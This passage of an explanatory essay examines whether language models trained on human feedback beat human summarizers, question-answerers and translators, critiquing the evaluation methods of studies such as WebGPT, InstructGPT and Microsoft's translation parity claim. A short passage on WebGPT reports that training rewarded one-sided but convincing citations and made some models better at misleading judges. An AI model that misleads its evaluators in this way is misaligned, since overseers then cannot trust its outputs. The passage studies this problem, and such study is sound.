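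Feedback can therefore improve a model even when the demonstrations are good, at least when there are enough of them. This supports Stiennon and colleagues' method more than their headline claim, because it shows that feedback beats further imitation but not that the resulting model beats a careful human writer. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that the models had probably not reached human-level performance, because the reference summaries were not as good as they could be.

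### When copying three sentences beats the human summary

Stiennon and colleagues also tried their Reddit-trained models on news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. This standard dataset, CNN/DM, uses the news sites' bullet-point highlights as its reference summaries. Judges rated these human-written references well below a simple baseline that copied the first three sentences of the article.

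| Summary | Average length (characters) | Average score (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |
| T5, a Google model trained to imitate the highlights | 316 | 5.92 |
| Highlights from the news sites (the references) | 314 | 5.54 |
| OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter model, trained to imitate the highlights | 300 | 5.40 |
| OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model, trained on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |

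The three sentences were about 50% longer than the highlights, which explains most of their lead. Among these three-sentence summaries, an extra 100 characters was associated with an extra 0.34 points. Shortening them by 161 characters, to the length of the highlights, would be expected to lower their score by about 0.55 points (1.61 × 0.34), to 5.68, which is still slightly higher than the highlights' 5.54.

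The researchers suspected that the judges had made a mistake, so they went through 143 of the comparisons. In 20 of them, judges had scored the copied sentences at least three points higher than the highlights. Thirteen of those 20 highlights left out a key point, often because the writer had assumed that readers had already seen the headline, which the dataset doesn't include. Ten of the 20 contained information that was not in the article. The researchers concluded that the judges had been reasonable and that the highlights were a doubtful choice of reference summary.

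The people who wrote the highlights may have done their job well. Highlights accompany a headline and an article on a web page, and they became "human summaries" only when researchers put them in a dataset. A rule that copies three sentences can beat them without understanding the article, so beating them doesn't establish much about a language model either. OpenAI reported that its Reddit-trained model would also outscore the highlights at equal length.

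A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), asked whether this result meant that the models were ineffective on news or that the news dataset was unfit for serious research. The dataset's problems were one reason Stiennon and colleagues had trained on Reddit instead. Simple copying works badly on Reddit posts, so the Reddit result is better evidence of skill at summarizing. But the reviewer also described reference summaries like the TL;DRs as usually noisy.

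### Paying for better summaries

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) replaced the references with summaries by people who were trying to write good ones, after first measuring how bad the existing references were. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judged whether each summary was faithful to its article. The references averaged 0.84 on CNN/DM, where 1 means that every judgment was favourable, and only 0.37 on XSUM, a dataset of BBC articles. Instruct Davinci, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, scored 0.99 on CNN/DM and 0.97 on XSUM.

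XSUM takes the bold introduction at the top of each BBC article as the summary, and the standard version of the dataset then removes it from the article. A fact that appears only in the introduction will look invented to a judge who reads the rest, so the 0.37 doesn't mean that BBC journalists get most of their stories wrong. Models can learn from these references to add unsupported facts. When Zhang and colleagues gave Instruct Davinci five of them as examples, its faithfulness on XSUM fell from 0.97 to 0.77.

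For a fairer comparison, the team hired six freelance writers who had experience with blog posts, product descriptions and similar work. It chose them through a trial in which candidates summarized five articles. The team asked the writers to summarize each article in around 50 words, as if for a newsletter that updates its readers on the news. Each summary took about 12 to 15 minutes and paid $4, or $16 to $20 an hour. The writers served only as a comparison, since the model had not learned from them.

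The researchers also matched the lengths of the summaries. Instruct Davinci tended to exceed its word limit, so they asked it for 25 words and got summaries that averaged about 50. Then they gave six judges the same 100 pairs of summaries, without saying which was which. Overall, the judges liked the freelancers' and the model's summaries equally, and they chose the freelancers' as more informative 51.1% of the time.

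On the same kind of material, the model easily beat the existing references but only tied with freelancers who had clear instructions and 15 minutes. The study reports no news background for these freelancers, and their pay was modest. The tie therefore doesn't show how the model would have done against experienced news editors.

The even split also hides disagreement between the judges. Their agreement on overall preference was barely better than chance (0.07, where 1 would be perfect). Zhang and colleagues found that each judge consistently favoured either the model or the freelancers, and attribute this to style. Instruct Davinci copied long stretches of the article, while the freelancers mostly paraphrased. If half the readers prefer each style, a 50% win rate reflects the mix of readers more than the quality of the summaries.

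One of the judges had also been a writer. This person paraphrased heavily when writing, but preferred the model's more literal summaries 57% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may want different things when they write and when they judge, which would give a model trained on judgments an advantage over one trained on writing. With 100 pairs, however, a 57% preference could be due to chance.

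### Summarizing whole books

A much longer task gave the opposite result. Wu and colleagues also used a version of GPT-3 to summarize the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the book site Goodreads. Two contractors read each book, and each wrote a summary. Reading took more than 12 hours on average, and writing took more than an hour. Each contractor then rated the models' summaries and the other contractor's summary from 1 to 7.

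GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, far less than a book, so the researchers split each book into about 200 passages on average. The model summarized each passage, then groups of those summaries, and so on until it had one summary of the whole book. The researchers trained it at these levels with the combination of demonstrations and feedback that had worked on Reddit posts.

The best model's summaries were much worse than the contractors' on average. Judges gave just over 5% of them a 6 and just over 15% a 5, scores they also gave to some of the human summaries. Many of the others read like lists of events. The method also lost context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand in a dance. The model saw only that passage and wrote that he was asking to marry her.

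Text length may not be the only reason models matched people on short texts but lost to them on books. The contractors who wrote the book summaries had training, pay and more than 13 hours for each book, whereas the Reddit posters had written theirs unprompted. The judges had also read the entire book, so they could notice when a summary missed the point.

The result is also specific to its time. By 2023, GPT-4 could process 128,000 tokens, close to the length of a typical novel. A model given the whole book at once no longer has to infer what a passage means from a page or two.

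### Doctors as writers and judges

The strongest claim about summaries by professionals comes from medicine. Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues (2023), in *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization*, tested eight models and chose GPT-4 to compare with experts. Ten doctors judged summaries of radiology reports, patients' questions and hospital progress notes, 100 of each. Without knowing which summary in each pair came from the model, they decided which was more complete, which contained less false information and which was more concise.

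The doctors rated the two summaries as equivalent 45% of the time, preferred the model's 36% of the time and preferred the expert's 19% of the time. Counting ties as half a win gives the model a win rate of 58.5%. Length cannot explain the model's advantage, because the summaries were about equally long in all three tasks. For instance, the experts' summaries of progress notes averaged 27 tokens and the model's averaged 29.

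Radiologists wrote the summaries of radiology reports during their normal work. Three medical experts wrote the condensed versions of patients' questions while preparing a research dataset, and a doctor checked them. For both tasks, GPT-4's prompt included as many similar cases with their expert summaries as would fit, so the experts were in a sense its demonstrators as well as the people it was compared with.

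The researchers looked for three kinds of fabricated information and found fewer cases of each in the model's summaries.

| Type of error | GPT-4 | Medical experts |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading something ambiguous | 6% | 9% |
| Changing a fact so that it is wrong | 2% | 4% |
| Adding information that the source doesn't support | 5% | 12% |

Some of the experts' errors were real and potentially serious, such as confusing left and right in a radiology report. In another case, a judge assumed the model had invented a urinary tract infection, when the expert had added it. But the 12% may include true statements. A doctor treating a patient knows things that are not in the text researchers later extract from the records. If the doctor mentions one of them in a summary, a judge who sees only the extract will count it as an invention, as with the BBC introductions in XSUM.

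Unlike most researchers, Van Veen and colleagues also studied what harm the errors could do. For 71 cases in which judges had found one summary more complete or more correct than the other, doctors imagined that a clinic had used the worse summary and rated how severe and how likely the resulting harm would be. The researchers scored the extent of possible harm at 22% for the experts' summaries and 16% for the model's, and its likelihood at 14% and 12%. These percentages are out of all the radiology and progress-note cases, assuming no extra harm where the two summaries were similar.

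These results favor the model, but with about 200 cases in total, gaps of two and six percentage points could be chance. The cases are also too few to reveal rare fatal errors. The doctors were estimating harm from a pair of texts, and nobody used the summaries to treat patients.

Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, question the claim that models outperform medical experts. They reviewed 30 studies published up to June 2024, including Van Veen and colleagues'. All 30 relied on existing or artificial records, and none followed what happened when clinicians used the summaries. Half drew on MIMIC, a single American collection of hospital records. Only two tested a model on a dataset it had not been trained on, and only one analysed risks to patient safety.

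These gaps make it hard to know how far any one result applies elsewhere. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026), a checklist for reporting studies of this kind, cites rates of invented content from 1.47% to 61.6%. With a range that wide, a model could beat doctors in one setting and do badly in another.

### Newer models and missing qualifications

More recent models write fluently enough that their remaining errors can be hard to see. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) checked 4,900 summaries by ten models for one such error, claims broader than those in the scientific texts being summarized.

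Suppose a trial finds that a drug relieved pain in 60 adults with mild arthritis. A summary saying that the drug relieves arthritis pain extends the finding to people the trial did not include. Most of the models made errors of this kind even when Peters and Chin-Yee asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases.

Newer models tended to do worse than older ones. The study's models are no longer the latest, so the percentages may not apply to current systems, but the trend is a reason not to assume that newer models make fewer errors of every kind. Dropping a qualification makes a summary shorter and easier to read, and a judge who doesn't check it against the paper may well prefer it. A model can therefore win more comparisons while misreporting more of the science. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest lowering the temperature and testing models specifically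 for overgeneralization.

*No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* (2026) compares summaries by experts with summaries that models produced using various prompts. All of them summarized a European and American consensus statement on rehabilitation after injuries to the meniscus, a piece of cartilage in the knee. The study found no significant difference between the experts' summaries and the models', which received high ratings. One would expect this if current models are about as good as specialists at such a task, but a single document can't establish that they are equal in general.

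### When models write the references

Poor references also distort automatic scoring, which researchers use when human judging would take too long. ROUGE, the most common method, measures how much of a summary's wording overlaps with the reference. Zhang and colleagues compared how ROUGE and human judges ranked systems on XSUM. The ROUGE ranking had a correlation of −0.27 with the human ranking for faithfulness, so systems with higher ROUGE scores tended to be rated less faithful. When the researchers used the freelancers' summaries as references instead, the correlation became positive.

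Good human references are slow and expensive to produce, and some researchers now use model-written ones instead. In *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 small models on 2,000 articles, using summaries by two larger models, Qwen1.5-72B and Llama 2 70B, as references. They argue that such summaries are better than the original references and that a model can write hundreds in a few hours. They also cite a finding that judges preferred model-written summaries to freelancers' summaries up to 84% of the time, whereas Zhang and colleagues found a tie.

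Xu and colleagues checked the new references against three sets of human ratings using BertScore, an automatic method that compares meaning more than exact wording. With the original references, BertScore's ranking of systems had an average correlation of 0.43 with human judgments of relevance. With model-written references, the correlation rose to between 0.73 and 0.74. The correlation for coherence rose much less, from 0.53 to between 0.58 and 0.59.

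Model-written references are therefore better than website highlights for scoring summaries, at least on relevance. But the scores measure similarity to the reference, so a system loses points for differing from it even when its own summary is better. Xu and colleagues averaged scores over two reference models because a system may write like a larger model from the same family and score higher for that reason. Averaging reduces that advantage, but it still can't reward a summary for being better than anything the two reference models would write.

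## Did assistants trained on human feedback beat the people who wrote their examples?

The comparison between WebGPT and its demonstrators was fairer than the earlier one in which OpenAI's models beat summaries written by Reddit posters. WebGPT's demonstrators earned an hourly wage, followed detailed instructions and used the same tools as the model.

### The same browser for people and model

Nakano and colleagues built a text-based web browser with commands to search Bing, follow a link, find a phrase on a page, scroll, go back, quote a passage and stop browsing. The model issued one command at a time and had no memory of earlier steps, so the program gave it a written summary of them. People saw essentially the same information in a more convenient layout. After browsing, the person or model wrote an answer that cited the quoted passages. The browser hid results from Reddit and Quora so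 that the model could not copy answers people had posted there.

Ten of the 56 contractors came from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and the other 46 came through Surge AI, which supplies training data. Nakano and colleagues do not report the hourly rate. In surveys of contractors who had completed at least 32 tasks, the vast majority said the pay was fair and they enjoyed the work, though a significant minority found it repetitive.

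Judges then compared the model's answers with the contractors'. They were told to give most weight to whether an answer contained unsupported claims, then to whether it addressed the core question, and then to extra helpful information, coherence and irrelevant material. The team considers the comparison fair because the contractors had written their answers to much the same criteria. The model won 56% of the time. On factual accuracy alone it did about as well as the contractors, so greater accuracy probably doesn't explain its lead.

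### Why a win over Reddit counts for less

The same model won 69% of comparisons with the highest-voted answers on the Reddit forum that supplied the questions. For this test, the team removed the citations from the model's answers, hired new judges and gave them only brief instructions.

Nakano and colleagues put more weight on the 56% than on the more flattering comparison with Reddit answers. In the Reddit comparison, judges saw no citations, which makes facts hard to check even with a search engine. Their instructions were brief, so it is unclear what they were rewarding. The model's style also differed from that of Reddit users, which may have revealed which answer was which. Reddit users had a different aim, because people go to that forum for original, simple explanations. Many questions there attract only a few low-effort replies.

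One randomly chosen question is why people decided that certain words were "bad". The top Reddit answer recommends a podcast about swearing and adds that curse words and swear words differ. WebGPT's answer, which cites a single page from Vermont Public Radio, is that each word has its own history and that such words tend to concern subjects people avoid in public. The Reddit answer is a friendly reply that doesn't explain why the words are considered bad, so almost any attempt at an explanation should beat it.

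Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, ran a similar study with better-qualified judges. They hired people with degrees in seven fields to compare highly upvoted Reddit answers with answers from a later version of GPT-3, which had no browser. Averaged across fields, the experts preferred GPT-3's answers 61.8% of the time. GPT-3 won 90% of comparisons in both economics and law but only 24% in history, where the human answers were longest. The average gives law and history the same weight, although one lawyer judged ten pairs and three historians judged 15 pairs each. Counting all 145 verdicts equally gives a win rate of 54%.

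Models have improved at this task since then. In *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (2024), experts preferred GPT-4's answers to human ones 80.7% of the time. GPT-4 won more than 80% of comparisons in history, and 60% to 80% in physics, biology and chemistry.

### Sixty-four attempts against one

WebGPT's 56% also depended on selection, since the model submitted the best of 64 attempts while each contractor made only one. A person would need 16 hours to make 64 attempts at about 15 minutes each.

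Judges preferred the selected answers to the imitation-trained model's single attempts 68% of the time. This makes it possible to estimate how a single attempt would have done against the contractors. On the reward model's scale:

lead of the selected answers over the contractors' = ln(0.56 / 0.44) ≈ 0.24

lead of the selected answers over single attempts = ln(0.68 / 0.32) ≈ 0.75

A single attempt would therefore score about 0.51 points below the contractors, which implies a win rate of 1 / (1 + e^0.51), or roughly 37%. This estimate assumes that judges' preferences fit on a single scale, which may not be true. But it suggests that the model was clearly worse than the people it imitated, and narrowly beat them only when one answer was selected from several attempts.

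Selecting among drafts is a legitimate part of the system, because a user who wants a good answer has no reason to care how many drafts it discarded. The selection does matter if someone takes the 56% as evidence that the model had become a better researcher than its human demonstrators. People would presumably improve too if they wrote several drafts and had a good editor, but Nakano and colleagues did not test that.

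### What the judges could not easily check

WebGPT fell short of people on TruthfulQA, the test built around popular misconceptions. Its answers were true 75% of the time, but both true and informative only 54% of the time. A small part of that gap arose because the team cut WebGPT's answers to 50 tokens and then deleted any unfinished sentence. This left about 3% of answers empty, and an empty answer counts as true. But WebGPT almost always tried to answer, whereas GPT-3, with a prompt that encouraged caution, replied "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions.

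The wording of a question may also have affected WebGPT's accuracy. Nakano and colleagues wrote three questions about each of 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions. "When did the moon landing happen?" is neutral, while "Why did the government fake the moon landing?" is worded as if the conspiracy were real. Questions worded as if the false belief were true seemed to produce more inaccurate answers, though 60 questions were too few to be sure.

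Judges who checked only whether a claim had support could miss many such errors, which helped the contractors too. In answering the question about bad words, the contractor repeated a statement from Dictionary.com that a racist comparison dates back "hundreds of centuries", which would be tens of thousands of years. A judge who followed the instructions could have counted the statement as supported.

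Judges also had trouble spotting subtle fabrications, so Nakano and colleagues did not directly test how often WebGPT produced them. Training rewarded the model for quoting sources that judges found convincing, even if those sources gave a one-sided picture of the evidence. The team saw early signs of this problem and expected it to get worse as models became more capable. In later experiments, training with human feedback made some models better at misleading judges.

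Experts might have judged WebGPT differently. Xu and colleagues compared 50 explanations that WebGPT's judges gave for their choices with 50 from their own experts. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and WebGPT's judges 20 times. The experts also treated completeness as decisive twice as often, while WebGPT's judges more often chose based on conciseness or specific detail. The two groups judged different questions, which may explain some of the difference.

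### Professional writers against Anthropic's assistant

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter assistant with freelance writers. The assistant learned from people's choices between pairs of responses, with no training stage in which it imitated answers people had written for it. The freelance writers had not taught the model anything, so the result can't show that it beat its demonstrators.

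Anthropic chose the writers on Upwork for their previous work and good reviews. It showed them some examples and asked them to write near-ideal conversations between a person and an assistant. The researchers then removed the writer's last reply from each conversation and had the model write 17 replacements. They ranked these with Anthropic's reward model and took the one in the middle. Crowdworkers preferred this reply to the writer's 56% of the time when the model was trained to be both helpful and harmless, and 51% of the time when it was trained only to be helpful.

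Taking the middle reply favors the model less than taking the best of 64, and Bai and colleagues did it to avoid cherry-picking. But it still filters out the model's worst replies. Suppose that one reply in ten is terrible, and that the reward model ranks the terrible replies lowest. The middle reply of 17 is terrible only if at least nine of them are, which happens about once in 87,000 prompts. A user who received one random reply per prompt would get a terrible one about once in ten prompts.

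Bai and colleagues urge caution about the result for other reasons. They considered many of the writers' prompts "softball questions" and thought they could come up with many on which people would do better. The conversations were often unrealistic, because few people would get much practical value from asking an assistant for that kind of help. They expected their models to fall well short of a skilled human assistant working by chat. The two win rates were also inconsistent with how the two versions compared with each other in ordinary conversations, so the researchers plotted the writers' level as a wide band.

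Some of the writers' replies were not very good. In one conversation, a person asks for everything the assistant knows about fracking. The writer begins by admitting they don't know exactly how it works, then gives a statistic that Bai and colleagues call arguably misleading. The model describes the process and both sides of the controversy, and the researchers think its reply may simply be better. Anthropic had hired people who could write well, and they didn't necessarily know much about subjects like fracking.

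In another conversation, the model answers a question about the origin of the word "gaol" with small mistakes that most readers would not notice without a reference book. Bai and colleagues conclude more generally that once errors are subtle enough, judges stop penalizing them properly, and training may no longer encourage the model to be right. The researchers had not expected crowdworkers to do much fact-checking. The crowdworkers often preferred replies with broken web links, and they agreed with the researchers on only about 63% of comparisons.

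The reward model had a similar weakness. The researchers gave it two replies to a question about how US presidential elections work. In one, the assistant admitted it didn't know and suggested searching online. The other was fluent and detailed but gave the wrong number of electors, and the reward model scored it much higher.

Other errors were obvious. When a researcher asked whether five is greater than seven, the model said yes, though any of the writers who lost to it could have answered correctly. The researcher pointed out that seven is five plus two, and the model gave a muddled explanation that ended by calling five the smaller number.

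### What Meta found in 180 examples

Meta's researchers made a broader claim in *Llama 2* (2023), their report on a family of openly available models. They say language models surpass human annotators in certain tasks, and they credit RLHF for these "superior writing abilities". They suggest that human-written examples may no longer be the gold standard for training.

Meta's argument rests on the familiar idea that people can recognize better work than they can produce, as with art. Meta holds that a model that only imitates annotators cannot become better than the best of them. But annotators are probably more consistent when they choose between answers than when they write them, and their choices can teach the model to avoid its worst answers and then to produce some that no annotator would have written.

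The argument is plausible, but Meta's evidence for it is weak. Annotators wrote 27,540 examples for Llama 2. The researchers compared the annotators' answers with the model's by hand on 180 examples and found that the model's were "often competitive". They report no win rate and describe no blind judging. The model in this check had learned only by imitation, so its performance can't show what RLHF added. A chart also shows poor answers becoming rarer with each version of Llama 2, but it compares the model with its own earlier versions, not with the annotators.

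They cite two other papers for the claim about surpassing annotators. One, by Gilardi and colleagues, is about labelling text. *From Conversation to Automation* (2025) lists it among studies in which language models beat crowd workers at tasks such as identifying a text's topic or stance, but a model that labels text well doesn't necessarily write well.

The check of 180 examples did justify Meta's decision to move its annotators from writing answers to comparing them. Meta eventually collected more than 1.4 million comparisons. If a model writes about as well as the typical annotator, paying annotators for more answers is probably poor value, even if the model doesn't write better than they do.

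### What InstructGPT beat

OpenAI could have run a much larger test with InstructGPT, whose training method became standard around the time ChatGPT appeared. About 40 contractors who had passed a screening test wrote the example answers for about 13,000 training prompts. But *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports no comparison between the model's answers and the contractors'. Judges compared InstructGPT only with other models. They preferred it to GPT-3 85% of the time, and to a model trained only to imitate the contractors about 73% of the time.

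The 73% is not a win rate against the contractors, and that rate can be much lower. WebGPT won 68% of comparisons with its imitation-trained version but only 56% with the people who wrote its examples.

OpenAI came close to comparing InstructGPT's answers with those its contractors wrote. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers shifted the reward model's scores, for a technical reason, so that the contractors' answers averaged zero. Any positive score was therefore above the contractors' average. But a positive score would not have shown that judges preferred InstructGPT's answers, because scores can rise while quality falls, as they did for OpenAI's over-optimized summaries.

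The researchers also published five of the contractors' answers beside the model's, without ratings. One task is to turn a recipe for stuffed zucchini into a shopping list. The contractor lists the ingredients, with a typo in the first word. InstructGPT begins with a baking instruction and adds quantities that aren't in the recipe, such as eight zucchini. Another task is to find one positive and one negative trend in a news story about employment. The contractor gives figures, one of them slightly wrong, while InstructGPT describes a positive trend that the story contradicts. Many readers would probably prefer the contractor's answer in both cases, but five examples are too few to show whether the contractors or the model did better overall.

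### Who writes the examples now?

When OpenAI trained WebGPT and InstructGPT, people were the only source of good enough example answers. Lambert writes that this changed within a year or two, as models of GPT-4's quality appeared, and that strong models now provide better example answers than most human writers can at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. This is an expert's judgment, not the result of a blind comparison, but it fits what developers do. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, began training its reasoning model R1 on more than 100,000 filtered solutions sampled from an earlier model. Some newer recipes train several specialist models and then teach a general model to match them. Kimi K3, another Chinese model, was trained this way from nine specialists.

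People still matter in other parts of the process. Lambert says leading labs regard human preference data as a competitive advantage. People also write prompts, work on tasks at the limit of what models can do, and establish the correct answers for tests.

Some of them still write ideal answers too. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) describes a project at Mercor, a company that sells training data. Hundreds of people wrote questions that a chatbot user might ask, along with an ideal answer to each and a detailed list of what made it ideal. A single task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. One writer, a former journalist who had moved into marketing and lost her work to AI, never learned whose model she was training, and the project ended within days of her joining. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work through its platform each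 week.

The lists of criteria may be more valuable than the ideal answers. A computer can test a piece of code by running it, but it can't test a financial analysis or an advertisement that way. For such work, developers can use a professional's criteria to score answers that the model generates itself, so the professional sets the standard more than they provide work for the model to copy.

A claim that a model beats "expert demonstrators" could refer to people paid at very different rates. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys. In AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, the median advertised rates for work in law, medicine and finance on December 4, 2026 ranged from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI, which had supplied most of WebGPT's contractors.

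OpenAI could thank many of WebGPT's contractors by name in its paper. But a model trained by other models learns from people only indirectly, and those people include everyone whose work shaped the earlier models.

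## Has machine translation overtaken professional translators?

Translation systems learn from millions of sentences that people have translated. Researchers usually compare the systems with professionals hired to translate new material, rather than with the demonstrators who translated the training sentences. Much of the evidence comes from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, where judges score human translations alongside those of competing systems.

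At WMT in 2025, systems beat the human translation in nine of the 15 language pairs that included one. A well-known 2018 claim that a system had matched professional translators no longer held when other researchers changed who judged the translations and what the judges could see.

### What Microsoft meant by parity

Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) reported in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that a Microsoft system translated news as well as professionals did. They used WMT's 2017 test set of about 2,000 sentences and paid a translation agency for new human translations. The translators were told to work from scratch, without online translation tools.

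Bilingual crowd workers then saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time, in random order. They used a slider to rate, from 0 to 100, how accurately each translation conveyed the Chinese sentence's meaning.

| Translation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's best system | 69.0 |
| Agency translation from scratch | 68.5 |
| Google Translate output corrected by an agency ("post-editing") | 67.3 |
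| Best system at WMT in 2017 | 62.3 |
| WMT's original human translation | 62.1 |
| Google Translate | 54.1 |

Microsoft's system combined nine models. Each proposed eight translations of a sentence, and a scoring formula chose one of the 72 candidates.

The system would have beaten WMT's original human translation by seven points. Hassan and colleagues chose a harder comparison because they knew such references could be very poor. They had seen crowd workers paste text into online translators, and some workers barely knew one of the two languages.

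The researchers defined parity as finding no statistically significant difference between the judges' scores for the system and for the human translation. But a small study can easily miss a real difference, so a system can reach parity under this definition because the researchers collected too little data.

Microsoft's own results show that such verdicts can be unstable. In one round, with at least 609 scores per system, its systems significantly beat the post-edited translations. When largely the same workers scored the same sentences again, the difference was no longer significant, which counts as parity under the study's definition.

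To show that two translations are about equally good, researchers should decide how large a difference would matter and collect enough data to rule it out. If they treat any win rate between 45% and 55% as a tie, they need about 400 independent judgments for the 95% confidence interval to fit between those limits, even if the observed rate is exactly 50%.

Microsoft's main result meets this standard fairly well. Its system scored 0.017 standard deviations higher than the agency, with a margin of error of roughly 0.07, based on at least 1,827 scores for each. The true margin of error is somewhat wider because the same workers scored the same sentences repeatedly. Still, these workers evidently saw little difference between the two. The main doubts are about what the workers could notice and which sentences they read.

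### Professional judges and whole articles

In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) gave Microsoft's translations and the agency's to professional translators with an average of 13.7 years of experience. Some judges saw the Chinese text and chose the more accurate translation, while others saw only the English and chose the better-written one. Each judge assessed both single sentences and entire articles.

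| Judged on | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Accuracy, whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

Much like Microsoft's crowd workers, the professionals had no significant preference in judging the accuracy of single sentences, but they significantly preferred the human translation when they judged whole articles. Excluding ties, the human translation's win rate rose from 46% for single sentences to 58% for whole articles. That increase is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance, although a handful of judges made all the choices.

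In one six-sentence article about an app, the human translator always gave the app's name as "WeChat Move the Car", while Microsoft's system translated it as "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". The system translated each sentence separately, so it had no way to keep names consistent, and judges who see one sentence at a time can't notice the inconsistency.

The fluency judges preferred the human translation even for single sentences, whereas Microsoft had asked its crowd workers only about meaning. Läubli and colleagues suggest that bilingual judges may also be more tolerant of literal translations, because most of the bilingual judges in their study were native Chinese speakers and the machine's English stayed closer to the Chinese.

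### Sentences that had already been translated once

Only half of the Chinese sentences in Microsoft's test came from Chinese news. The other half came from English articles that people had translated into Chinese for WMT, so the system was translating them back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, with a narrower vocabulary, which probably makes it easier for a machine to translate.

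Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, separated the two halves. Two professional translators and three language-technology researchers who spoke both languages ranked the agency's, Microsoft's and Google's translations of sentences from 49 articles. They read the sentences in order and could see the neighbouring ones. The team turned the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, which, like Elo, infers ratings from wins and losses.

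| Sentences and judges | Agency | Microsoft | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From English articles, all judges | 0.77 | 1.06 | No |
| From Chinese articles, all judges | 1.94 | 1.20 | Yes |
| From Chinese articles, professionals | 2.25 | 1.20 | Yes |
| From Chinese articles, non-professionals | 1.32 | 0.94 | No |

The agency's translations had a clear lead over the machine's on the Chinese articles but not on the English ones. Professional translators saw a bigger gap between the two than the researchers did. Experts and lay readers disagree about other kinds of writing too, but here the professionals also agreed with each other more often than the researchers did (a kappa of 0.25, against 0.13).

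The panel had only five members, but Toral and colleagues found the same pattern in the scores from Microsoft's own crowd workers. On sentences from Chinese articles, the agency's translations scored about five points higher out of 100 than the system's. On sentences from English articles, the system scored slightly higher, but the difference was not significant. The human translations therefore led on the kind of text that a Chinese–English translator would normally receive, even though Microsoft had found a tie overall.

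### How much professionals differ

The same research groups pooled their work in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020). They also ordered a second professional translation from another agency, which had a native English speaker revise it.

Professional judges who read whole articles found Microsoft's agency more accurate than the new agency 64% of the time and less accurate 27% of the time. That gap is wider than the one between Microsoft's agency and Microsoft's system (52% to 37%). The new agency's lead over the system on accuracy, 50% to 41%, was not significant. A researcher who had hired the new agency could therefore have reported parity on accuracy, even with professional judges and whole articles.

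A bilingual member of the team then looked for errors in 150 sentences without knowing who had translated them.

| Sentences containing | Microsoft's agency | New agency | Microsoft's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 81 | 103 | 118 |
| An incorrect word | 51 | 52 | 85 |
| Missing content | 22 | 62 | 34 |
| Wrong word order | 1 | 4 | 17 |

Judges preferred the new agency's English to the system's on fluency by 61% to 18%, but the agency's translators or reviser had often dropped details to make sentences flow. More than half of the sentences from Microsoft's agency also contained an error, so "professional quality" was a lower standard than it might sound.

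The study recommends that professional translators judge the translations, read whole documents, and assess fluency as well as accuracy. It advises against heavily revising the human translations for style and against testing on text that is itself a translation. Its evidence covers only news, one language pair and a few judges.

### Czech, German and the "super-human" claim

At WMT in 2018, an English–Czech system scored significantly higher than the human translation, though the organizers warned against treating this as parity. The next year, WMT used only texts originally written in the source language and showed judges more of the surrounding document. Under those conditions, according to Läubli and colleagues, the human translation scored significantly higher than the same system.

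Even after the 2019 changes, Facebook's English–German system scored above the human translation, a result the organizers described as super-human performance. Toral challenged this claim in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020), citing the judges' limited translation skills and the limited context they saw. His new evaluation supported parity for English–German but not superiority.

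Results for Czech were more mixed. In 2020, Martin Popel and colleagues compared their system with a professional agency in a blind test that gave judges context. The judges rated the system higher for preserving meaning but the agency higher for fluency, so which is better overall depends on the purpose. Someone reading foreign news for information might choose the system, while a newspaper that wants to print the article might choose the agency.

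### Counting errors

Another way to score a translation is to have professionals mark every error. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), they label each error by type, such as mistranslation or grammar, and by severity, and a formula adds up the penalties. In the version that Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google used in 2021, a major error usually adds five penalty points and a minor one usually adds one. A paragraph with one major and three minor errors would get eight penalty points.

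Freitag and colleagues applied MQM to translations from WMT 2020, using professional translators who could see the whole document. The professionals clearly rated the human translations above the systems', whereas WMT's crowd workers had rated some systems at least as highly. A judge using a single slider can reward a translation for a good general impression, while a judge using MQM has to look for specific faults.

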